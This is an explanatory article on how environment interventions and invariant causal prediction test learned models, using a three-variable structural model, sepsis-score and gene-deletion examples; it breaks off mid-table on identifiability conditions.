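# Changing mechanisms, inputs or outcomes: how environment interventions test a learned model

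## What is an environment, and where can an intervention change it?

A learned model is a rule, fitted to past data, that predicts an outcome from a set of input features. Its developers usually check it on cases they left out of the fitting, which works well if future cases come from the same source as past ones. Often they don't, because hospitals buy models fitted elsewhere and medical practice changes over the years. So researchers also test models in changed settings. The conclusions they can draw depend on what changed, which the theory of causal models can describe precisely.

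The Epic Sepsis Model predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured how well this first version worked at four US health systems. They used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a wider range in earlier validations, from 0.47 to 0.83.

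The score may perform differently across hospital systems because their patients differ. Wong and colleagues also found sepsis in 2.2% of hospital encounters at one system and 7.1% at another. The first version of the score used antibiotics as an input, and doctors' prescribing habits vary, so the same illness can produce different inputs at two hospitals. The recorded outcome also depends on local practice, because the study counted patients as septic only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics at about the same time. A hospital that tests more readily could therefore record more sepsis. Several of these differences could explain the gap between 0.65 and 0.84, and they call for different remedies.

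### Environments, equations and interventions

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a period or an experimental condition, in which the data follow one fixed joint distribution. This distribution, P(X, Y), gives the probability of every combination of features X and outcome Y. An experimenter can create environments by randomising some of the features. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen's *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) is more concerned with environments that nobody designed, where unknown and poorly controlled interventions produced the differences between them.

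Someone still has to decide where one environment ends and another begins. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Each writer could have been a separate environment, but the shuffle merged them into one and discarded the information about which patterns hold from writer to writer.

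To describe how environments differ, one needs a description of how the data arise. A small system with three variables, which Arjovsky and colleagues use in a slightly more general form, is enough for most purposes:

C = N_C  
Y = C + N_Y  
Z = Y + N_Z

Think of C as a risk factor, Y as the severity of an illness and Z as a laboratory reading that the illness pushes up. A model has to predict Y from C, from Z or from both. Each line is a structural equation, which sets a variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise stands for everything else that affects the variable. Here N_C, N_Y and N_Z are independent standard normal variables, meaning that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and carries no information about the others. (If two noises did move together, some common cause would be missing from the system.)

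The equation describes causation in one direction only. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of umbrellas. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. Likewise, a technician who miscalibrates the laboratory machine changes Z but not how ill the patient is.

A mechanism is the process that sets a variable from its direct causes and its own noise. We can write it as a structural equation or as a conditional distribution, P(variable | direct causes), so the mechanism of Y is P(Y | C) and the mechanism of Z is P(Z | Y). P(Y | C) is the outcome mechanism because Y is what the model predicts, and P(Z | Y) is a feature mechanism because Z is one of the model's inputs.

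An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023), all environments share one underlying causal model, and each environment replaces one or several of its structural equations. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) does not require the other mechanisms to stay the same. It counts any modification of the mechanisms as an intervention, which, as the paper acknowledges, includes going from any causal model to any other over the same variables. This broader definition is convenient in mathematics, but a tester learns little from knowing that such an intervention took place.

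Interventions can be hard or soft. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, for instance by replacing Y = C + N_Y with Y = 3. A soft intervention keeps the dependence on the causes but changes its form, as in Y = 0.5C + N_Y. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives examples from biology. A perfect gene knockout is hard because the gene's activity no longer responds to anything upstream, while gene silencing is soft. Definitions of a hard intervention differ slightly. Schölkopf and colleagues define it as setting the variable to a constant, whereas *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) also allows random values, as long as their distribution doesn't depend on the causes. The broader definition is more useful here because a tester may want to force a range of outcomes.

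In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) distinguish two kinds of soft intervention: a mean shift, which adds a constant to an equation, and an edge-strength shift, which changes how strongly one cause acts. If a machine reads two units too high, the mean of Z has shifted. If it registers only half of each patient's severity, the edge from Y to Z has weakened. Both are types of mechanism shift, a change in how a variable depends on its direct causes.

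### The same change in two factorisations

Now suppose a tester has data from two environments and finds that P(X, Y) differs between them. That finding alone does not locate the change. Any joint distribution splits into a product in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

Both equations hold for all data whatever, and a change that is simple in one product is usually complicated in the other.

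The first two variables of the small system, C and Y, illustrate this. Before any change, C has variance 1, and Y given C has mean C and variance 1. It follows that Y has variance 2, and C given Y has mean Y/2 and variance 1/2. Suppose an intervention raises the variance of C to 4 and leaves P(Y | C) unchanged. This changes one factor in the product P(C) P(Y | C) but both factors in the product P(Y) P(C | Y). Y now has variance 5, and C given Y has mean 4Y/5 and variance 4/5. A tester using the second product would therefore report two changes, although the intervention made only one.

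Schölkopf and colleagues give a real-world example using weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations stand at different altitudes in the two countries, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs. The conditional distribution of temperature given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the same physics produces it. The distribution of altitude given temperature is not stable in this way. They call a factorisation of the joint distribution causal if every factor is a mechanism, and they call the other factorisations entangled.

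When the model's input X is an effect of the outcome Y, the simple product is P(Y)P(X | Y). In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images were positive for pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain shadow appears on 90% of images with pneumonia and 10% of images without it at both places. By Bayes' rule, the probability of pneumonia given the shadow is then 82% at Mount Sinai and 10% at the NIH. P(Y | X) differs between the two places because P(Y) does, even though P(X | Y) is the same.

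The standard vocabulary of dataset shift rests on these factors. Under covariate shift P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays. Under label shift, also known as prior probability shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). (Usage varies: some authors keep "concept drift" for the narrower case in which the function linking cause and effect changes and the noises do not.)

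These definitions describe patterns in distributions, whereas an intervention causes such patterns. The same intervention can fit different definitions, depending on which variables the model uses. In the earlier three-variable example, widening the distribution of C causes covariate shift for a model that uses C, or C and Z together, because P(Y | C, Z) depends only on the mechanisms of Y and Z, and neither changes. For a model that uses Z alone, the same intervention causes label shift, because P(Y) changes and P(Z | Y) does not. It also meets the definition of concept shift, because P(Y | Z) changes.

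Different interventions can also produce the same kind of shift. Changing the mechanism of Z and changing the mechanism of Y both alter P(Y | C, Z), so both count as concept shift for a model that predicts Y from both C and Z. However, the old rule for predicting Y from C alone works as well as before after the change to Z, but is wrong after the change to Y.

Subbaswamy and colleagues discuss a medical case where missing this distinction could lead to deaths. A model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the admission policy more often sent them straight to intensive care. The designers wanted to use the model to decide whom to admit, before any patient has benefited from that policy. The relation between asthma and death therefore differs between the records and the admission decision, although the disease is the same. If the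 records had included intensive care as a variable, the probability of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would have been stable across both settings.

An input shift is a change in the distribution of a cause that leaves every mechanism downstream of it unchanged. Covariate shift is the broader term for a statistical pattern in which P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same, whatever produced the change.

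The statistical patterns can still rule out some explanations. Suppose all four systems in the sepsis example ran the same score. A pure label shift cannot change the AUROC of a fixed score, because AUROC is calculated by comparing septic patients with non-septic ones, and the proportion of each does not affect the result. The difference in incidence therefore cannot by itself explain the spread between 0.65 and 0.84, so P(X | Y) must have differed as well.

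### Do mechanisms really change one at a time?

The causal factorisation is useful only if its factors tend to change separately. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, state this as an assumption, the independence of cause and mechanism. For a cause C and an effect E, the mechanism P(E | C) contains no information about P(C), and vice versa, so if the mechanism changes, there is no reason to expect P(C) to change at the same time. Their example is splicing, in which a cell cuts and rejoins its RNA. The basic machinery may be much the same across species whose genomes have very different statistics.

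The assumption usually fails against the causal direction, as the small system shows. There, Y is still C + N_Y, with noise variance 1. If V is the variance of Y, the best guess of C given Y is (1 − 1/V)Y, so the coefficient is 1/2 when V = 2 and 4/5 when V = 5, as before. The distribution of Y is therefore enough to work out the coefficient for predicting C from Y, whereas the coefficient for predicting Y from C is 1 whatever the variance of C.

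The idea is much older than machine learning. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, built on Ragnar Frisch's notion of autonomy. Structural equations are autonomous if replacing one leaves the others unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this property modularity. Economists care about it because a government that changes a tax rule wants to know which equations will still hold after the change.

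Econometricians disagreed early on about what carries over from the past to the future. In a discussion recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo suggested that it may be a parameter, rather than the expected value of y for given x. Another participant called this unclear and partly mistaken, because it is easy to give examples in which the expected value is itself invariant. Both seem to have been partly right. In the three-variable system, the expected value of Y given C is C, whatever the distribution of C. Changing that distribution changes the expected value of Y given Z, but not the coefficient of 1 in the equation for Z.

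The philosopher Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that a successful explanation must appeal to generalisations that are invariant, or stable, under certain sorts of changes. A generalisation that holds only over a limited range of interventions is still worth knowing if we also know the range. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to its load until the load is too heavy.

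This claim about the world can be false. Schölkopf and colleagues in 2012 cite cases, from earlier work by Amos Storkey, in which P(C) and P(E | C) change together, such as when the datasets correspond to different values of a common cause of C and E. Hospitals look like a clear example. In the sepsis study, the two sites that consisted only of large referral centres had higher sepsis rates, longer stays and later onset than the two sites that included community or safety-net hospitals. The type of hospital plausibly influences who comes in, how staff treat them and what staff measure.

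An intervention can also change who is selected into the data. For example, a clinic might admit people who are either at high risk or already visibly ill. Low risk then goes with severe illness more often among its patients than in the population, because the clinic doesn't admit low-risk people who aren't visibly ill. If the clinic lowers its admission threshold, P(C) and P(Y | C) both change among its patients, even though nobody's biology has changed.

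The assumption is plausible for a mechanism of nature "that does not care what we feed into it", as the 2012 paper puts it. It is less plausible when the mechanism includes doctors, who may order cultures and antibiotics sooner when an alert appears, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. Those orders help to define who counts as septic, so the model's output can affect the outcome it is supposed to predict.

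Schölkopf and colleagues (2021) propose a weaker hypothesis that leaves some room for such cases. Their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small distribution changes usually affect only a few factors of the causal factorisation. This seems a reasonable default for a changed camera or a new supplier of test kits. It is much less safe for a move between two countries' health systems, where a tester would want evidence that only a few factors had changed.

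### Three predictors before any shift

A developer might fit any of the three rules below to this system. All three are least-squares predictors, meaning that they minimise the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. For comparison, ignoring the features and always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 2, the variance of Y.

The cause-only predictor uses C. Since Y = C + N_Y, and C does not help predict N_Y, the best prediction is C itself. This leaves N_Y unpredicted, so the error is 1.

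The effect-only predictor uses Z. Its coefficient is the covariance of Y and Z divided by the variance of Z, which is 2/3, so the prediction is 2Z/3. Substituting Z = Y + N_Z gives a prediction error of Y/3 − 2N_Z/3, whose mean square is 2/9 + 4/9, or about 0.667.

The two-feature predictor starts from C and uses Z to estimate the noise in Y. The difference Z − C equals N_Y + N_Z, the sum of two noises with equal variance, so the best estimate of N_Y is half the difference. The prediction is therefore C + (Z − C)/2, which simplifies to (C + Z)/2. It differs from Y by (N_Y − N_Z)/2, and the error is 0.5. Because all the noises are normal, no other function of these two features, linear or nonlinear, has a lower error.

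| Predictor | Formula | Mean squared error before any shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-only | C | 1 |
| Effect-only | 2Z/3 | 0.667 |
| Two-feature | (C + Z)/2 | 0.5 |

On held-out data from the same environment, the two-feature predictor is by far the most accurate and the cause-only predictor the least, so a developer with data from only that environment has good reason to use Z.

More data from that environment would not reveal which variable is the cause either. Suppose the arrows are reversed, so that Z is normal with variance 3, Y is 2Z/3 plus independent noise of variance 2/3, and C is Y/2 plus independent noise of variance 1/2. This backward system generates the same joint distribution of C, Y and Z as the original and differs only in how it responds to interventions. In it, 2Z/3 is the true mechanism of Y, and the rule that uses C predicts Y from one of its effects.

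### Four places to intervene

An intervention on the three-variable system can act in four places.

| Place | Example of a new equation | Mechanisms that stay |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of C | C = 2N_C | those of Y and Z |
| Value of Y | Y = 3 | those of C and Z |
| Mechanism of Y | Y = 0.5C + N_Y | those of C and Z |
| Mechanism of Z | Z = 0.5Y + N_Z | those of C and Y |

The division into changed inputs, changed outcomes and changed mechanisms is one of convenience, because all three change a mechanism. C has no causes inside the system, so its mechanism is its distribution, and an input shift changes that mechanism. Forcing Y to a value replaces the mechanism of Y. Separating this from a softer change is still useful in practice, because C carries no information about the outcome when somebody forces Y, whereas it still predicts Y when the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.5, and a developer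 could refit the rule.

A tester can also produce an outcome shift, a change in the distribution of Y, without forcing Y, for example by drawing severe cases five times as often as mild ones. This resampling produces label shift, which replaces no equation and leaves P(C, Z | Y) unchanged, so severe cases still have high values of C. Forcing Y breaks the link between C and Y. A resampled dataset and a forced one can therefore have the same distribution of Y and the same relation between Y and Z, while C is informative about Y only in the resampled one.

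Theories of robust prediction differ in which of the four places they allow environments to vary. Invariant causal prediction, developed by Peters and colleagues, looks for causes by testing which predictive relations hold across environments. It permits interventions on any variable except Y. Arjovsky and colleagues also let the noise of Y vary within a finite range, and the training environments in their version of this system change the noise of C and the noise of Y together.

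## How does invariant causal prediction test a set of predictors across environments?

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) searches the features for the direct causes of the outcome. It relies on the outcome mechanism staying the same while other things change, and the user does not need to know which variables the changes acted on.

### The invariance assumption

Peters and colleagues first state the assumption for linear models. There must be a vector of coefficients γ* such that, in every environment,

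Y = Xγ* + ε

where X is the row of features and ε is noise (a constant term is allowed but omitted here). The features can have any distribution, and a different one in each environment. The coefficients γ* and the distribution of ε have to be the same everywhere. The noise must also be independent of the features with non-zero coefficients, which form the set S*. In the three-variable model, with C and Z as features, γ* is (1, 0), the noise is N_Y and S* is {C}.

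The general form does not assume linearity. A set of features S is invariant if P(Y | X_S), the distribution of the outcome Y given the values X_S of those features, is the same in all environments. In the hospital example, this means that patients with the same values for the features in S have the same distribution of outcomes at every hospital.

This is equivalent to Y = g(X_S, ε) with the same function g and the same noise distribution in every environment. If g and the noise distribution are fixed, the conditional distribution is too. Conversely, let ε be uniform between 0 and 1, and let g return the corresponding quantile of Y given X_S, so that ε = 0.5 gives the median. If the conditional distribution is the same in every environment, so is g.

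Peters and colleagues deliberately stated the assumption without the word "causality". Their Proposition 1 connects the two by showing that the direct causes of Y satisfy the assumption when the data come from a structural equation model and the environments arise from interventions on any variables except Y. The interventions can be hard or soft, and they can act on several variables at once. The result holds because no intervention changes the equation for Y, so its coefficients and noise distribution are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the direct causes.

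Indirect causes may fail this test. Suppose diet affects an illness only through blood pressure. If one hospital treats high blood pressure aggressively, diet has less influence on blood pressure there, so P(illness | diet) changes while P(illness | blood pressure) stays the same.

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, points out that Haavelmo already knew that causal variables lead to invariance. ICP goes in the opposite direction, from invariance to causes, which is harder because sets other than the direct causes can also be invariant. With only one environment, every set is invariant. Adding an irrelevant feature to the direct causes also usually leaves the set invariant. In simulations with eight features, Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, found that sets made of the true causes and one extra feature that Y does not influence passed the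 invariance test 92% to 100% of the time.

### The procedure

ICP deals with this ambiguity by keeping only what all the passing sets agree on. The user picks a significance level α, the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a set that is in fact invariant, and then takes three steps:

1. Test every subset of the features for invariance, including the empty set.
2. Keep each subset that the test does not reject.
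3. Report the features that appear in all the kept subsets.

For example, suppose a tester has data from the original three-variable model and from a second environment where the variance of C is 4 instead of 1. With unlimited data, testing the four subsets gives the following results.

| Feature set | Best predictor and its error, original | Best predictor and its error, C widened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
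| Empty | 0, error 2 | 0, error 5 | Rejected |
| {C} | C, error 1 | C, error 1 | Kept |
| {Z} | 2Z/3, error 0.667 | 5Z/6, error 0.833 | Rejected |
| {C, Z} | (C + Z)/2, error 0.5 | (C + Z)/2, error 0.5 | Kept |

ICP reports C, the only feature in both {C} and {C, Z}. The set {C, Z} passes even though Z is an effect of Y, because nobody changed Z's mechanism.

Another option is to report the smallest set that passes instead of the intersection of all passing sets. Patel compared the two rules on simulated data with 1,000 features and 2,000 cases. In only eight runs, the smallest-set rule produced an average of 0.62 false causes per run, and the intersection rule produced none. A set that passes by mistake can be reported as the answer under the smallest-set rule, but it can only remove features from the intersection.

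ICP also gives confidence intervals for the causal coefficients. For each kept set, the user computes an ordinary interval for every coefficient from the pooled data, setting the coefficient to 0 for features outside the set. The final interval for a feature covers its intervals from all the kept sets, so it is wide if those intervals differ greatly.

The main practical difficulty is that the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature. Thirteen features have 8,192 subsets, and thirty have over a billion. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) describes the exhaustive search as prohibitive when there are many features. Peters and colleagues suggest testing the empty set first and stopping if it passes, because the intersection is then certain to be empty. The user can also limit the size of the subsets, or first screen the features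 with an ordinary regression, but ICP cannot recover a cause that the screening removes.

### Two tests of invariance

For linear models, Peters and colleagues propose two tests. Both check whether the regression coefficients and the variance of the residuals (the differences between outcomes and predictions) are the same across environments, which is a somewhat weaker condition than full invariance.

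The first is based on a test published by the economist Gregory Chow in 1960. To test a set S, the user holds out one environment e, regresses Y on S in the remaining data, and uses that regression to predict the outcomes in e. Let D be the vector of prediction errors. The test statistic is

DᵀΣ⁻¹D / (σ̂² n_e)

where n_e is the number of cases in e, σ̂² is the residual variance in the remaining data, and Σ allows for the fact that the coefficients are only estimates. If S is invariant and the noise is normal, this statistic follows an F distribution and should be close to 1. The user repeats the test with each environment held out in turn, and rejects S if any p-value is below α divided by the number of environments.

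If the user tests the set {Z} in the example and holds out the environment with the wider C, the regression fitted in the other environment is 2Z/3. Its mean squared error is 1 in the held-out environment and 0.667 where it was fitted, so the statistic settles near 1.5 as the data grow.

The second test is faster. The user fits a single regression to all the data, compares the residuals between environments with a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances, and corrects the p-values for multiple testing. This method is approximate because it ignores the sampling error in the coefficients, but it extends easily to nonlinear and logistic regression. The Chow test is slow on large datasets, so Peters and colleagues run it on a random subsample.

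Fitting one regression to the data from all environments can hide part of a difference between them. For {Z}, with equal numbers of cases in the two environments, the pooled coefficient is 7/9, which lies between the separate coefficients of 2/3 and 5/6. The residual variances are then 0.70 and 0.85, a ratio of only 1.2. To reject {Z} four times out of five at the 5% level, a user would need roughly 190 cases per environment with the Chow test and roughly 1,200 with the pooled test. The gap isn't always this large, and Peters and colleagues got very similar results from the two methods in their simulations.

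Neither test suits every kind of data. Bühlmann warns that if the true relation is strongly nonlinear, a linear test will typically reject every set. The general form of the assumption requires testing whether Y is independent of the environment given X_S, which is harder to do correctly.

### The guarantee and the empty answer

Write Ŝ for the set that ICP reports. The guarantee is that Ŝ contains nothing outside S* with probability at least 1 − α. The proof takes one line:

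P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test does not reject S*) ≥ 1 − α

If the test does not reject S*, then S* is one of the sets ICP intersects, so the intersection contains only predictors in S*. Since S* is invariant, a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Under the conditions of Proposition 1, S* can be taken to be the set of direct causes, so ICP reports a false cause with probability at most α.

ICP can run thousands of tests at level α without correcting for their number because it can include a false cause only if it wrongly rejects S*. The confidence intervals can also fail if the interval computed for S* misses the true coefficients, so their coverage is at least 1 − 2α.

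Peters and colleagues checked the guarantee in 100 simulated settings, with 1,000 datasets each. ICP reported a false cause in at most about 5% of datasets, as intended, while every alternative they tried had error rates of 40% or more in some settings. However, ICP misses true causes because it is designed to avoid reporting false ones. It was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, while LiNGAM, which infers the direction of causation from non-normal noise, was best in 54.

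The guarantee also requires the test's actual error rate to match its nominal level. On Patel's simulated data, the best test rejected the true causes 6% to 9% of the time at a nominal level of 5%, and one published test rejected them almost every time. Once S* is left out of the intersection, the answer can include false causes. In one of Patel's experiments, with 1,000 cases, the intersection rule reported 0.38 false causes per run for this reason.

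ICP often reports no causes at all. This is a legitimate result, because the empty set is contained in every S* and so cannot include a false cause. It doesn't mean that Y has no causes among the features. The environments may simply be too similar in the relevant respect. Suppose the second environment changes the mechanism of Z to Z = 0.5Y + N_Z and leaves C alone. The distribution of Y is then the same in both environments, so the empty set passes and the intersection is empty. (The next section takes up which environments allow ICP to find all the causes.)

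Too little data can have the same effect. If the widened-C example had only a few hundred cases per environment, the pooled test would often fail to reject {Z}. The test would then keep {C}, {Z} and {C, Z}, which have no feature in common. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) criticises methods based on invariance tests for being conservative and losing power in finite samples, and this example shows one way that can happen.

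ICP also returns no predictors if every set fails the test. In that case, an assumption is probably wrong. For example, the relation may be nonlinear, or an intervention may have acted on Y itself. The intersection alone doesn't distinguish this case from one in which many sets pass but have no predictor in common, so it helps to check which sets passed as well.

### Predicting the effects of gene deletions

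The main real-data test of ICP in the original paper uses the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 samples of ordinary (wild-type) yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues treated each gene in turn as the outcome Y and looked for other genes that directly influence its activity. The wild-type samples formed one environment and the deletion strains formed the other. Many different interventions can be combined in one environment because a relation that holds under each of them also holds in the mixture, but pooling them can make ICP less likely to find a cause.

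The deletions also let the researchers check ICP's answers. If ICP identified gene A as a cause of gene B, they could check whether B had changed in the strain lacking A. They had to keep that strain out of the analysis, so they divided the deletion strains into three groups and, for each possible cause, used only the two groups that did not contain its deletion. They also left out any strain in which the deleted gene was the outcome, as Proposition 1 requires.

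Testing every subset of 6,169 genes was infeasible, so the researchers first used a regression method called boosting to pick ten candidates for each outcome, then tested sets of at most three. They used α = 0.01 with a correction for the number of genes, and made a prediction only if at least one set fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1. They also kept only cases where ICP identified a single cause.

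A prediction counted as correct if deleting the supposed cause pushed the other gene's activity into the lowest or highest 1% of its wild-type range. About 9.2% of gene pairs meet this criterion, so random guesses would be right about that often. With the pooled test, ICP made eight predictions that could be checked, and six were correct. Random guessing would get five or more of the eight right less than once in a thousand attempts. The competing methods got only one or two of their top eight predictions right.

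The result depends on the settings, as the researchers' own variations show. The lasso in this table is another regression method for picking candidates.

| Invariance test | Candidates chosen by | Correct, fit threshold 0.1 | Correct, fit threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled residuals | Boosting | 6 of 8 | 9 of 21 |
| Pooled residuals | Lasso | 5 of 8 | 8 of 17 |
| Chow | Boosting | 3 of 4 | 6 of 7 |
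| Chow | Lasso | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |

Every combination did better than chance, but the counts are tiny. With the pooled test, the looser threshold more than doubled the number of predictions and lowered the success rate to below half. If the assumptions had held exactly, the chance of no false causes would have been at least 99%, so two errors out of eight suggest that they did not hold. Peters and colleagues think these data probably violate both the linearity assumption and the assumption that there are no strong hidden influences. Some of the apparent errors could also be noise, since the check relies on a single measurement for each deletion. Even a correct prediction shows only that deleting A affects B, possibly through other genes.

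In *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016) returned to the yeast data and combined ICP with a resampling method to rank the predictions more stably. According to Bühlmann, the top five predictions were all correct, as were seven of the top nine. He also notes that ICP found few causes in a system of more than 6,000 genes.

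### Making environments from observational data

ICP can also be used without an experiment. Peters and colleagues analysed records of 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 US high schools, with 13 attributes such as test scores, family income and whether the parents had college degrees. The outcome was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They created two environments by splitting the pupils at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, which was 10 miles.

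Such a split is valid if the splitting variable is not a direct or indirect effect of Y. Once we know the direct causes of Y, a variable that Y does not influence carries no further information about it, so P(Y | direct causes) is the same in both halves. Distance to college meets this condition because it comes before the degree. Splitting on an effect of Y would make P(Y | direct causes) differ between the halves, even though every case came from the same mechanisms. In the three-variable model, if we split on Z, Y will be higher for the same value of C in the high-Z group than in the low-Z group.

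The pupils' chances of getting a degree differed enough between the two groups to reject the empty set. Of the 8,192 possible feature sets, 1,565 passed. Only two features had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero. A high test score made a degree more likely, and having a father without a college degree made it less likely.

Both findings are plausible, but there was no experiment to check them against. The analysis also assumes that distance has no direct effect on getting a degree. One could doubt this, since pupils who live near a college can save money by staying at home. A strong direct effect should have led the test to reject every set, which didn't happen, but the test could have missed a weak one. There may also be hidden variables, such as parents' expectations. Peters and colleagues show that ICP may then report indirect causes of Y as well as direct ones, although under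 fairly general conditions it still should not report effects of Y.

### Discovering causes and testing a trained model

ICP uses environments to discover causes, and it refits a regression for every set of features. A tester with a trained model f keeps it fixed and only checks whether its output relates to the outcome in the same way in every environment. The tester can check whether P(Y | f(X)) stays the same, which for a sepsis score would mean that patients with a score of 8 have the same risk at every hospital. Another option is to check whether the residuals Y − f(X) keep the same distribution.

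These two checks can disagree. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) shows that the best predictor based on the direct causes has the same mean squared error in every environment if the noise is added to a function of those causes. Without that condition, the error can change just because the inputs have changed. Suppose Y = C + C·N_Y, so that outcomes vary more for people with extreme values of C, and the model predicts C. If the variance of C rises from 1 to 4, so does the mean squared error. A test of the residuals would reject this model, although P(Y | f(X)) has not changed and no better prediction of Y from C exists.

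The reverse can happen when a hidden variable H affects both the feature and the outcome. Let C = H + N_C and Y = C + H + N_Y, with independent standard normal H, N_C and N_Y, and let the model's prediction again be f(X) = C. The residual is H + N_Y, which does not depend on the variance of N_C. But if that variance rises from 1 to 4, the expected value of Y given C falls from 1.5C to 1.2C, because C is less strongly correlated with H. The model therefore passes the test of the residuals but fails the test of P(Y | f(X)).

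Bühlmann describes a linear result for predicting how residuals will behave in unseen environments that add shifts to the variables. If a fixed model's residuals are uncorrelated with the variables that produce the shifts, the distribution of the residuals will stay the same under larger shifts in the same directions. The result does not cover changes in the coefficients.

A test of P(Y | f(X)) can also fail when the model uses the right features but is only a rough approximation. Cases with the same fitted value can have quite different features, and the mix of features differs between environments. With a rough model, this difference can look like a change in the outcome mechanism. In one of Patel's simulations, a test that grouped cases by a regression's fitted value instead of by the features themselves rejected the true causes 49% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. A tester who sees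 such a failure should compare cases with similar features before concluding that the model relies on the wrong features.

Passing also doesn't prove that a model relies only on causes. When only the distribution of C changes, the predictor (C + Z)/2 passes both checks even though Z is an effect of Y. ICP drops Z in this case because {C} also passes, but someone testing a single model has no other sets to compare it with.

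When statistical power is low in discovery, too many sets pass the test, so ICP reports fewer causes or none. When the test is applied to a trained model, low power instead lets a bad model pass. For example, the effect-only predictor 2Z/3 has a residual variance of 0.667 in the original environment and 1 after the variance of C rises to 4. With 50 cases from each environment, an F-test at the 5% level would miss this difference about 70% of the time. A tester who reports that a model passed should therefore also report how large a change the data could have detected.

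## Which environment changes make the test informative?

ICP can learn from an environment change only if the change is both valid and informative. A valid change leaves the outcome mechanism unchanged, so the direct causes of Y still pass the test. An informative change makes wrong feature sets fail. Two hospitals with identical patients and practices are a valid pair of environments, but every feature set passes the test. Forcing Y to a fixed value makes the wrong sets fail, but it also replaces the outcome mechanism, so the direct causes fail too.

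### Valid changes

An experimenter can usually ensure validity by intervening only on variables other than Y. Hidden causes of Y make this harder. Peters and colleagues show that the observed direct causes still pass the test if they are unrelated to the hidden ones and no intervention affects the hidden causes or anything upstream of them. Suppose the severity of an illness is Y = C + H + N_Y, where C is observed and H is smoking, which is unrecorded and independent of C. If one region discourages smoking and H falls, illness is milder there at every value of C. The set {C} then fails the test, although C is a direct cause and the equation for Y is unchanged.

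A user who splits existing data into environments must avoid splitting on Y, its effects or its hidden causes. In the school data, for example, parents with high expectations might choose to live near a college, so a split by distance would partly be a split by parental expectations, a hidden cause of Y. Even a valid split may be uninformative, and Peters and colleagues leave open which causes a split of purely observational data can identify.

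An invalid change is more likely to leave the user with no answer than with a false one. For example, intervening on Y itself usually makes every feature set fail the invariance test, so ICP returns nothing.

### Changing C and changing Z

How much we can learn from a valid change depends on where it acts. With the three-variable model in the previous section, ICP returned C when the distribution of C widened. It returned no variables when only the mechanism of Z changed, from Z = Y + N_Z to Z = 0.5Y + N_Z. The table shows the results for each feature set in the second case.

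| Feature set | Best predictor and its error, original | Best predictor and its error, Z changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0, error 2 | 0, error 2 | Kept |
| {C} | C, error 1 | C, error 1 | Kept |
| {Z} | 2Z/3, error 0.667 | 2Z/3, error 1.333 | Rejected |
| {C, Z} | (C + Z)/2, error 0.5 | 0.8C + 0.4Z, error 0.8 | Rejected |

(The coefficient for {Z} happens to be 2/3 in both environments, so a test that compared only coefficients would keep this set. The doubled error gives it away.)

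ICP returns no features, but the test still rules out Z as a direct cause because both sets that contain Z failed. ICP's output includes only the features that must be causes, while the list of passing sets also shows which features cannot be causes.

What differs between environments matters more than how many there are. A hundred hospitals with differently calibrated machines would still be uninformative, because the distribution of Y would be the same in all of them. By contrast, one hospital with a wider range of C is enough to identify C.

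Which changes are informative also depends on what the user wants to know. Someone testing a trained model may care more about exposing its reliance on Z than about finding the causes of Y. As the previous section showed, the two-feature predictor (C + Z)/2 passes when only C widens. Changing Z exposes the predictor's reliance on Z, although ICP finds no causes of Y from that change.

### Interventions that identify every cause

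In Theorem 2, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds all the direct causes in linear models with normal noise, given unlimited data, if the user compares ordinary data with data from any of the following kinds of intervention.

| Intervention | What it does | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Do-intervention | Fixes a feature at a constant | Each feature has an experiment to itself, and the constant differs from the feature's ordinary mean |
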